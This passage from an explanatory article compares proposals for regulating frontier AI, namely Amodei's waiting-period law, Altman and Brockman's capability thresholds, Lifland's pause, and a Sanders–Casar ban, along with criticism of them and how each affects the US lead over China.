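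A law of this kind solves the problem of domestic rivals but not foreign ones. If each wait delayed the next American model by its full length, and Chinese developers didn't slow down, between two and six waits would use up a lead of 6 to 12 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, since companies could keep working with older models. Amodei would combine the rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China, which might preserve the lead longer.

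David Sacks, co-chair of the American president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but makers of small custom models can't. The exemption for smaller companies answers much of this objection if the law defines a frontier company narrowly, but it leaves the dangers of small models to some other law.

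OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with developers putting safeguards in place before each new threshold. They also want common standards, so that companies that spend longer on safety don't lose out. Their proposal resembles a series of safety cases and would be easier to reconcile with Steel's principle than a lone pause.

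Others think these plans are too weak. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. This plan can pass the consistency test as long as the talks end before the United States loses its lead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Unless other countries adopted a similar ban, this would be a lone pause without an end date and would have the same weakness.

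By early December, Congress had passed none of this, although The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that the Democrats' midterm gains had made safety legislation more likely. Amodei's plan also omits the number that Steel's procedure requires first. He would block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but he would leave it to a qualified government agency to set those levels.
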